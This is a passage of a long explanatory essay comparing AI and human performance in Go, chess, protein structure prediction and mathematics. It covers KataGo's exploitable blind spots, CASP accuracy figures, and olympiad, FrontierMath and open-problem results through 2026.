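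KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes corrective training on "blind spot" positions that continued through 2025. It also lists a privately tuned network that is about as strong as the official ones in normal games, or slightly stronger, but may lack some of the latest corrections. Two networks with the same rating can therefore have different weaknesses.

In August 2026 the Go analysis service AI Sensei switched to KataGo's new transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, which are improvements in ordinary positions. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect that a transformer alone will remove the problem with rings, and it is not known whether the new networks could withstand a newly trained attacker.

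### Go positions with known answers

KataGo also makes mistakes when nobody has trained a program to provoke them. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) measured such mistakes using endgame puzzles that a special solver can answer exactly. Most of the board is already settled in these puzzles, and the rest divides into small separate areas. The solver works out each area and combines the results. In each of the original puzzles, White can win by half a point, but only with perfect play.

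The table shows how often KataGo chose a correct move.

| Test positions | Number | Weak network, 100 positions searched | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 positions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| The same puzzles, redrawn for the solver | 22 | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Later positions from nine of the puzzles | 126 | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

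The original puzzles have only one or two correct moves, while many of the easier positions have four to ten. Small error rates also add up over a game. When KataGo, searching 500 positions per move, played the solver starting from positions in the set of 126, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

Searching more positions did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 positions, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo's estimate of the only winning move's chance of success never reached 40%, and it chose a losing move. In another, it found a winning move in a short search but dropped it in a longer one. Many mistakes involved long corridors of territory with nearly equal values, where KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

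The two networks' ratings are a poor guide to this difference in accuracy. On KataGo's own scale, which is based on games between its networks, the strong one is rated 13,489 and the weak one 7,098. Under the Elo formula, the weak network would score about one point in 10^16 games against the strong one. Yet with a short search it solved 44% of the original puzzles, compared with 74% for the strong one.

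These error rates measure KataGo's distance from perfect play in unusually delicate positions. They don't measure its lead over people, since no people took the test, and a player who is ten points ahead can make a half-point mistake and still win. But the results are a reason not to assume that a dominant program is nearly perfect. Husna and Müller mention the board game Awari, whose two best programs were thought to be nearly perfect until researchers solved the game and found that the programs had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

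### Fortresses in chess

Stockfish has trouble with some positions that people find easy. In a *fortress*, one side has fewer pieces but the other side cannot break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra rooks that can do nothing useful, and Black can safely move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A person can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as a win for White until its search comes close to the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move.

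The essay gives another example from an online puzzle. Its author and a friend concluded that a line ended in a fortress about ten moves later, but the site marked their answer wrong. When they played through the engine's preferred line, the engine's evaluation eventually changed to a draw. According to the essay, Leela Chess Zero does no better in such positions, even though it relies more on a neural network and less on deep search.

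One commenter replied that fortresses are rare and that Stockfish's developers have had little reason to improve how it handles them. The developers accept a change only after it passes a series of test games, and code for detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a version that handled fortresses better but played slightly worse overall. The author accepted that this fault could probably be fixed but saw a deeper one. Some composed puzzles have solutions that run for a couple of hundred moves. People can see the solution because every move is effectively forced, but an engine misses it because there are too many branches to search.

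There is much less evidence here than for Go, and the mistake usually does less harm. If Stockfish wrongly evaluates a drawn position as winning, it can keep playing for a win and still get the draw. It loses half a point only if it gave up a real win to reach the fortress. KataGo's mistake with rings, by contrast, turns a won game into a lost one. The essay's main point is that Stockfish beats every human despite this weakness, so a system can defeat people without understanding everything better than they do.

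### A large lead with holes in it

Both programs have a large average lead over people, with particular kinds of position in which they do worse than a person would. How much such a hole matters depends on how often an opponent can reach it. Suppose a program scores s in ordinary games and always loses when the hole appears, which happens in a share q of games. Then:

expected score = s × (1 − q)

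Suppose a program scores 99% against an opponent, except in games where a particular weakness appears, which it always loses. If the weakness appears by accident in one game in a thousand, the program's score falls to 98.9% and its rating lead shrinks from 798 points to 782, which hardly anyone would notice. If the opponent can bring it about in nine games out of ten, the score falls to 9.9% and the program is 384 points behind.

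KataGo's weak spots make its lead over humans look different from an expert's lead over a novice. Human experts have weak spots too, such as openings they have never studied, but a novice can't normally learn one method that beats a champion fourteen times out of fifteen. A champion who lost that way would work out what had happened and avoid the mistake in the next game, whereas a fixed network repeats it until its developers retrain it.

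The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo because nobody can train a program against a fixed copy of a champion's mind for thousands of days of computing time. People might have weaknesses that only such a search would reveal. KataGo's weakness also stayed hidden for a long time in ordinary use. Professionals and amateurs had been playing and studying with the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their work.

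Developers can also train programs against known weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Their own defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

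## Protein structure prediction: errors measured against experiment

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out this shape from the order of the amino acids. Laboratories can measure the same shape with X-rays, electron microscopes or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR).

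Measuring one protein's structure can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that structures had been measured for around 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested predictions blind every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to finish or publish. The organisers release only the sequences, research groups send in predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the measured ones. Groups typically have three weeks per target, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, while automatic servers have about three days. Most CASP targets are harder to predict than a newly measured structure picked at random.

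### RMSD and GDT_TS

Both of the main scores start by laying the predicted structure over the measured one. They usually compare one backbone atom per amino acid and measure distances in ångströms (Å). A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If the distances between matching atoms are d₁ to dₙ, the root-mean-square distance is:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

The second score, GDT_TS, averages four percentages:

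GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of atoms within 1 Å of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. The scoring program looks for the best alignment at each of the four distances, but the example below uses a single alignment for simplicity. It compares two predictions for a chain of 20 amino acids.

| Prediction | RMSD | RMSD of the best 95% of atoms | GDT_TS |
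|---|---|---|---|
| 19 atoms off by 0.5 Å, one off by 10 Å | 2.3 Å | 0.5 Å | 95 |
| All 20 atoms off by 1.5 Å | 1.5 Å | 1.5 Å | 75 |

The first prediction is better almost everywhere, but it has the worse RMSD because squaring gives the one stray atom so much weight. Using GDT_TS or leaving out the worst 5% of atoms limits this effect. However, GDT_TS treats errors of 0.2 Å and 0.9 Å the same, so it cannot distinguish a very good prediction from a nearly perfect one. By a common rule of thumb, random guesses have a GDT_TS of around 20, a roughly correct overall shape scores about 50, and scores above 90 are comparable with experiment.

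### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, entered the fourteenth round, CASP14. It starts from the target's sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other organisms. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together as the protein evolves, so positions that vary together are probably close. The network builds a table of the relations between every pair of amino acids and refines it using the constraint that the distances between any three points must form a possible triangle. It then moves each amino acid into place in three dimensions and feeds the result back through the network several times.

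Jumper and colleagues report the errors on 87 protein domains, parts of a protein that fold more or less independently. The figures are median errors, excluding the worst 5% of each domain, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Atoms compared | AlphaFold 2 | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å (0.85–1.16) | 2.8 Å (2.7–4.0) |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å (1.2–1.6) | 3.5 Å (3.1–4.2) |

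AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. A few poor predictions pulled its average down to 88 over 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*.

CASP also ranks groups by how many standard deviations each group's GDT_TS lies above the average, added up over all targets. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* quotes totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the second-placed group. Over roughly 90 targets, AlphaFold 2 therefore averaged 2.7 standard deviations above the field and the runner-up 1.0. Like an Elo rating, this measure depends on who else took part.

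AlphaFold 2 also remained accurate outside the contest, with a median backbone error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative in the training data. Some increase in error from the contest was likely because these were whole chains, in which a small mistake in the angle between two domains moves many atoms.

### Accuracy by type of target

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but most of the leading groups built their methods on AlphaFold 2. Scores rose slightly for single chains and greatly for complexes of several chains. CASP16 followed in 2024, the year DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which also handles RNA, DNA and small molecules. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) summarises the CASP16 results.

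| Type of target | Accuracy in CASP16 (2024) |
|---|---|
| Single protein chains | Median GDT_TS above 90 for the best model of each target |
| Protein complexes | About 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains, for the best model of each target |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure is already known |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3, average nearly 2 Å |
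| Molecules with several shapes | Partial success on 5 of 10 targets, high accuracy for a new shape on one |

For single chains, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that no group of methods missed a target's basic fold entirely, and calls the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved". Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room for improvement in the backbone. Large proteins were the main remaining difficulty. In 21 of the 54 units that CASP scored, even the best model had a GDT_TS below 90, and 18 of those 21 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids. AlphaFold 3 and a server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median score, but the AlphaFold 2 server scored more than ten points lower on seven targets, so recent progress on single chains has mostly meant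 fewer large errors.

The score for complexes combines the share of predicted contacts between chains that are real with the share of real contacts that were predicted. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies attached to their targets are especially hard to predict, probably because the two molecules share no evolutionary history from which a program could infer contacts. The group that did best on them combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and still did poorly on three of eight complexes.

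Deep learning was no better than traditional methods at predicting the shape RNA folds into. Most programs found the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks and missed the unusual ones. In one example, the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs in the measured structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of training data, since the public archive of structures added only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024.

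Many drugs are small molecules that bind to proteins. Researchers usually count a prediction as a success if the error in the molecule's position is below 2.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that a chemist deciding what to make next would need about 1 Å, which AlphaFold 3 achieved in roughly half the cases. That rate may be optimistic, because most of the test proteins were well-known drug targets with similar structures already available. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were much worse. Their rank correlation with the measured strengths (Kendall's τ) was 0.42, so, ignoring ties, a method would put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Giving the groups the measured structures did not improve their predictions of binding strength.

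CASP (2026) described these results as suggesting a "performance plateau" and designed the next round, CASP17, around the weak areas: antibodies, RNA, large or viral proteins and molecules with several shapes. The organisers presented the CASP17 results at a conference in Rome that began on 30 November 2026. Xinhua (2026) reports in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in the overall scores for single chains, antibody complexes and complexes as a whole. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best candidate. The announcement, which came from the supercomputer centre, gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended. Even average scores would be hard to compare with those of CASP16, because the organisers deliberately looked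 for difficult targets.

There is some evidence of progress outside CASP. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, an open program whose predictions greatly extend the catalogue of protein shapes. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that ESMFold2 and two other new programs, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests. Tamarind sells access to such programs, though it says it was sceptical at first because many similar claims had failed under independent scrutiny.

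### Looking for a human competitor

Nobody predicts protein structures in their head, so AlphaFold can't be compared with an unaided human expert. CASP has separate categories for automatic servers and for groups in which people may intervene, but those people also use software. For much of CASP's history, the groups with human input did better than the servers.

By 2024 that advantage had largely gone. Yang-Server, which is automatic, had the highest GDT_TS on single chains in CASP16 and the best score for contacts in complexes. It did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, mainly by preparing the related sequences more carefully. Two other teams, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, led the assessors' own ranking of complexes when each team's best model counted, and led by less when only its first choice counted.

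Since both servers and expert groups now rely on AlphaFold, comparing them shows how much experts can add to it. Experts can cut a long protein into pieces, generate thousands of candidate models or use a physics-based method. These steps help most with complexes, while for single chains they can add little to what a server does. Even so, CASP listed 195 registered expert groups and 74 servers during the CASP17 season.

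Foldit players come closer to folding proteins by hand. In this online game, people pull and twist a protein on screen and score higher for shapes with lower calculated energy. They have automatic tools and can write scripts, so they aren't unaided either. They look weak at pure prediction in the few cases with published numbers. Foldit Wiki, a fan site that copies CASP's scores, lists one target on which Foldit's fifth-ranked entry had a GDT_TS of 42 and came 265th out of 369. The best server scored 66.2 and the best expert group 66.0. However, this was not Foldit's best entry, and a single target is weak evidence of the players' overall ability.

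*Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* provides a more informative comparison because players tried the same CASP13 target twice. When they started from server predictions alone, they could not get close to the real structure. They reached it when they also had a density map from an electron microscope, which shows roughly where the atoms are. In another puzzle, players started with a map and a fully stretched-out chain, and first found the fold on the second day.

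Foldit's best-known successes also involved maps. In 2016, *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* described a contest between 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two computer programs to build the structure of a yeast protein unlike any in the public archive. The Foldit players won, but every competitor had an experimental map as well as the sequence. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) used 58 puzzles, each with about 80,000 submitted solutions, to improve structures laboratories had already published. Some of the winning solutions used only scripts and automatic tools. These results show that people can be very good at fitting a chain to a measurement, which is a different skill from predicting the shape without one.

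Results from general-purpose AI systems indirectly suggest how hard the task is without specialised software. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on CASP16 targets, with a time limit and no help from other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without them. With the databases, the agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 when they could copy from a very similar structure, but less than half its score when a search found no match.

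A score of 24 is barely above random guessing, and it may overstate the agents' ability because the CASP16 structures were public by the time of the test. Ouyang raises the same concern about memorised data in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*. A person without databases or the ability to write programs would presumably do no better, though nobody seems to have tested this.

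### Experiments also disagree

The remaining candidates for comparison with AI are the scientists who measure structures in the laboratory. Predictions are judged against their results, but two measurements of the same protein also differ. A protein bends slightly when it packs against its neighbours in a crystal, and its shape can change with temperature or the surrounding solution. We therefore can't expect a prediction to match one crystal structure more closely than a second crystal structure would.

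Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues measured this floor in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023). They took 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair showing the same protein in two different kinds of crystal, and compared the differences within each pair with AlphaFold's errors. Side chains are the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone, and the figures for them cover only those that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence.

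| Measure | AlphaFold against a crystal structure | Two crystal structures of one protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone RMSD | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same after removing gradual distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains at least 1.5 Å apart | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly conflict with the experimental data | 7% | 2% |

The second row shows that much of the backbone error comes from AlphaFold placing distant parts of the protein slightly wrongly relative to one another, although it usually gets each local region right. If a smooth bend makes the prediction match the experimental structure more closely, the remaining error is as small as the difference between two experiments.

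The first row makes AlphaFold look a little better than it is, because both crystal structures contribute to the 0.6 Å difference between them. If they deviate equally and independently from some typical shape, each is off by 0.6/√2, or about 0.42 Å. AlphaFold's own deviation from that shape would then be √(1.0² − 0.42²), or about 0.91 Å, roughly twice as large. This is approximate, because the calculation strictly applies to averages of squares and the figures are medians.

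AlphaFold attaches a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each amino acid. Terwilliger and colleagues checked how far the score can be trusted.

| Confidence score | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The confidence scores are useful because errors rise steadily as confidence falls. But even in the highest-confidence group, one amino acid in ten was more than 2 Å from its measured position, and the median error was 0.6 Å, twice the difference between matching atoms in two crystals of the same protein. Only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins are in this group, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the others are probably in stretches with no fixed shape, for which experiments could not find a single structure either.

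Some of these disagreements may not be AlphaFold errors. In one protein that Terwilliger and colleagues examined, the prediction disagreed with the experimental map where the map itself was unclear, and the chain may take more than one position there. Predictions have also exposed mistakes in experiments. In CASP16, an assessor compared predictions with the microscope data and suggested corrections to three of the measured structures.

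Kryshtafovych and colleagues believe that predictions for most single chains already agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Their main evidence is that scores stopped rising between 2022 and 2024, despite the release of AlphaFold 3. Scores would also have stopped rising if the methods had stalled, and nearly all of them were built on AlphaFold. The results of Terwilliger and colleagues suggest that predictions could still improve somewhat below 1 Å, where GDT_TS cannot detect improvement. However, they tested single AlphaFold predictions, while the CASP figures use the best model that any group submitted for each target, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

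### Faster than the laboratory

For single protein chains, AlphaFold 2 cut the error of the best rival method by about two thirds, and typical predictions are now slightly less accurate than a second experiment would be, though occasionally the prediction is more accurate. For RNA and many antibody complexes, laboratory experiments are still far more accurate than predictions. The lead over an unaided person can't be measured because an unaided person can't attempt the task.

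AlphaFold's clearest advantage over experimentalists is speed. By 2023, predictions were available for 200 million protein sequences, about 2,000 times the number of distinct proteins whose structures laboratories had measured over several decades. AlphaFold was trained on those measurements, and prediction programs remain weakest where laboratories have measured the least.

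## Mathematics: solve rates, open problems and speed

People and AI systems attempt the same mathematical problems, so they can be compared directly, unlike in protein structure prediction. On tests with known answers, the best AI systems went from about the level of strong human teams in 2025 to almost perfect scores by September 2026. During 2026 they also began to settle famous open problems far faster than the whole mathematical profession ever had. That rate depends on speed and spending as well as skill.

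### Olympiad scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students under 20. They have two sessions of four and a half hours each to write full proofs for six problems. Each proof earns up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

| Year | Best AI scores | Students with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 35 (Google DeepMind and OpenAI) | 5 |
| 2026 | 42 (RedNote and Huawei) | 7 of 666 |

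The 2025 scores (recalled in Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*) came from full marks on five problems and no marks on the sixth, which was just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, thought the result showed little that was new. The five problems the models solved are rated between 5 and 25 on MOHS, a difficulty scale for olympiad problems. One of Google's models had solved a problem rated 30, or "medium-hard", a few months earlier.

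In 2026 the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei announced perfect scores on the IMO. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), AI companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers by a deadline. RedNote said it allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported a perfect 42 points for each.

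The best AI systems therefore tied with the top 1% of contestants, and the test cannot rank them higher. A system with a 90% chance of solving each olympiad problem has a 53% chance of a perfect paper, while a system with a 99% chance on each problem has a 94% chance. A single perfect paper hardly separates the two, although the second system fails a tenth as often on each problem. The test also compares AI with the best teenagers, not the best mathematicians.

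### FrontierMath and its human teams

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a harder test, with 350 original problems written by experts. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) explains that Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 of them and Tier 4 contains 50 exceptionally difficult ones. Many would take a human specialist hours or days. A model submits its final answer as a short Python program and gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

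In 2025 Epoch AI invited about forty subject-matter experts and exceptional mathematics undergraduates to MIT. They formed eight teams, each with four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares the teams with o4-mini-medium, then the best AI system on the benchmark.

| Competitor | Share of the 23 questions solved |
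|---|---|
| Average human team | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% |
| Best human team | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% |

Whether the model did better than humans depends on which row is used as the human score. All the human scores would probably have been higher with more time. A team that divided the questions among its members had a little under an hour of one person's time for each question, far less than many of them need. The scores also depend on who took part, because a question about one branch of number theory is easy only for someone who works in it. Eight teams were much more likely than one to include somebody who knew the right technique.

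AI scores then rose quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the start of a forecasting survey for 2025 was 2%, or 24% including OpenAI's o3 model. By the end of the year it was 40.7%, just above the median forecast of 40%. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. That figure most likely refers to Tiers 1 to 3, as headline figures usually do.

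If each problem counts as an opponent, the Elo formula converts the rise from 40.7% to 94% into a gain of about 540 points in nine months. This is only an illustration, because the problems vary widely in difficulty and the points aren't comparable to chess points. The test has little room left to measure improvement, because at 94% only 18 of 300 problems remain unsolved. A better model could solve a few more, but some of the 18 may have errors in their official answers.

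When o3-mini was a current model, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* raised another objection, that FrontierMath questions call for different skills from writing proofs, which is most of a mathematician's job. The questions need answers that a computer can check, such as whole numbers or matrices. The objection was a good reason for caution at the time, but the proofs of 2026 show that it no longer applies to the best systems. A high score on short answers still doesn't guarantee good proofs from every model.

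FrontierMath can't show that AI is better than all of humanity, because somebody had to write each problem and know its answer. The right specialists with enough time could presumably score close to 100%. Only open problems avoid this limit, because nobody has solved them yet.

### Counting resolved conjectures

AI companies can choose which results to announce, so their announcements are weak evidence of how many important problems AI can solve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then counts how many have been solved.

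AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before December 2026. That is more than mathematicians solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an older study, provides a rough check on the human rate. It collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and estimated how long they had stayed open. The times to proof fitted a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, people would resolve about 0.7 of any 100 notable conjectures in a year, or 0.35 in six months. The count of 32 is about 90 times the six-month figure. Djbinder's figures allow at most 31 resolutions in the previous 34 years, which would make the count at least 70 times the human rate.

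Ranking by mentions avoids selecting problems because AI had solved them, and it favours problems that people have worked on extensively. But some conjectures appear in hundreds of papers mainly because other results assume them, so a frequently mentioned problem isn't necessarily difficult or important. The ranking may also understate what people achieved earlier, because a problem solved in 1995 had fewer years to collect mentions as an open problem and may have missed the top 100.

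ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems (18%) among the hundreds of results OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The ranking relies on AI judgements of importance, whereas Epoch AI asked mathematicians to grade the significance of its own list of open problems because results vary so much in value (*About FrontierMath*).

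Counts of solved problems from less famous lists need more care. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is a literature search rather than a new solution. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) reports that the resolved share rose from 35.5% to 47.2%, an increase of 224 problems. Its dates are those of database updates and don't show who or what solved each problem.

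The data don't support the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. The suspicion is plausible because a single number can refute a statement about all whole numbers, and a fast computer can try a great many. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues find 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%.

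### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the spacing of prime numbers. A standard formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below any number x, and the size of its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter have horizontal coordinates between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that these coordinates are all ½. If none of them is greater than some value θ, the error is at most about x^θ.

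Before October 2026, nobody had proved a fixed upper limit below 1 for θ. OpenAI's release included a 199-page proof that no zero lies to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none lies to the left of 1/8. For x = 10^24, where there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes, this limits the error to roughly 10^21, ignoring slowly growing factors. The full hypothesis would limit it to about 10^12.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He released millions of lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages on paper (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its library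 of mathematics verified the proof. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a week earlier forecasters had expected a solution around 2035. Yudkowsky argues that AI's earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's guidance matters for any comparison between AI and people, because it makes the proof a joint result. The evidence does not establish Marcus's conclusion, since nobody has run the same models for the same time without Alpöge, or with a less able mathematician. Mathematicians working without such models had also failed to solve the problem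 in 167 years.

### 3-SAT and P versus NP

People contributed much less to another major result. In the logic problem 3-SAT, an algorithm must decide whether n unknowns, each either true or false, can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps, and the best earlier algorithms needed about 1.3^n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least c^n steps, for some fixed number c above 1. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

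The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October 2026, and Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation and states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Two companies' models solved the same long-standing problem in the same month, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

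The result leaves open the larger question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis but would still be too slow to meet this definition. For n = 10,000, it would need about 10^30 steps, while an n³ algorithm would need 10^12.

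In late November, Anthropic released a proof resolving a problem that computer scientists had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December that P versus NP was still open. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November that he felt a proof was not far away. Fortnow, who has followed the problem for decades, does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

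### Skill, speed and the number of attempts

A large monthly output could come from great skill or from a huge number of attempts. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and that a company makes N independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A system with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a system with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance in ten. Their results would look the same to outsiders, even though the second system is a hundred times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. To tell the two apart, outsiders need to know how many problems a company tried, how many attempts it made at each, and how much it spent.

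Companies have not always published how many problems their models failed to solve. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's explanation that people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but Willison (2026) notes that it did not say how many others it had spent that much on without success. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried, and recalled a remark by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that the failures included the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

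Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to obtain the 372 results in its October release. OpenAI says that 63% of the results (about 234) are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. By 10 October it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, so the totals may still change slightly.

| Set of open problems | Attempted | Solved | Solve rate |
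|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list of open problems, August 2026 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release, full or partial results | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |

The two 6% figures match by coincidence, since both the models and the problems differ. OpenAI had announced a rate of 45% before the October release, so the choice of problems probably has a large effect on the rate.

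Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this means 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and a cost of $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI can't have used thousands of agents on each problem, as it had for earlier results. The limit on the zeros of the zeta function is an exception, which OpenAI says did not come from the standard procedure.

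If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the company spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the whole set, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Failed attempts may have cost more, since a model that finds no proof might run until it reaches its limit. Even at several times that price, a solution would cost less than a mathematician's annual salary.

An AI can do a lot of work in three hours of computing. A person who thought in words at the speed of ordinary speech, about 150 a minute, would need about 80 hours to get through a million tokens and about 1,700 hours for 20 million. At forty hours a week, that is between two weeks and ten months. It is therefore fairer to compare one attempt to a mathematician working on a problem for some months, though mathematicians don't think only in words and the conversion is crude.

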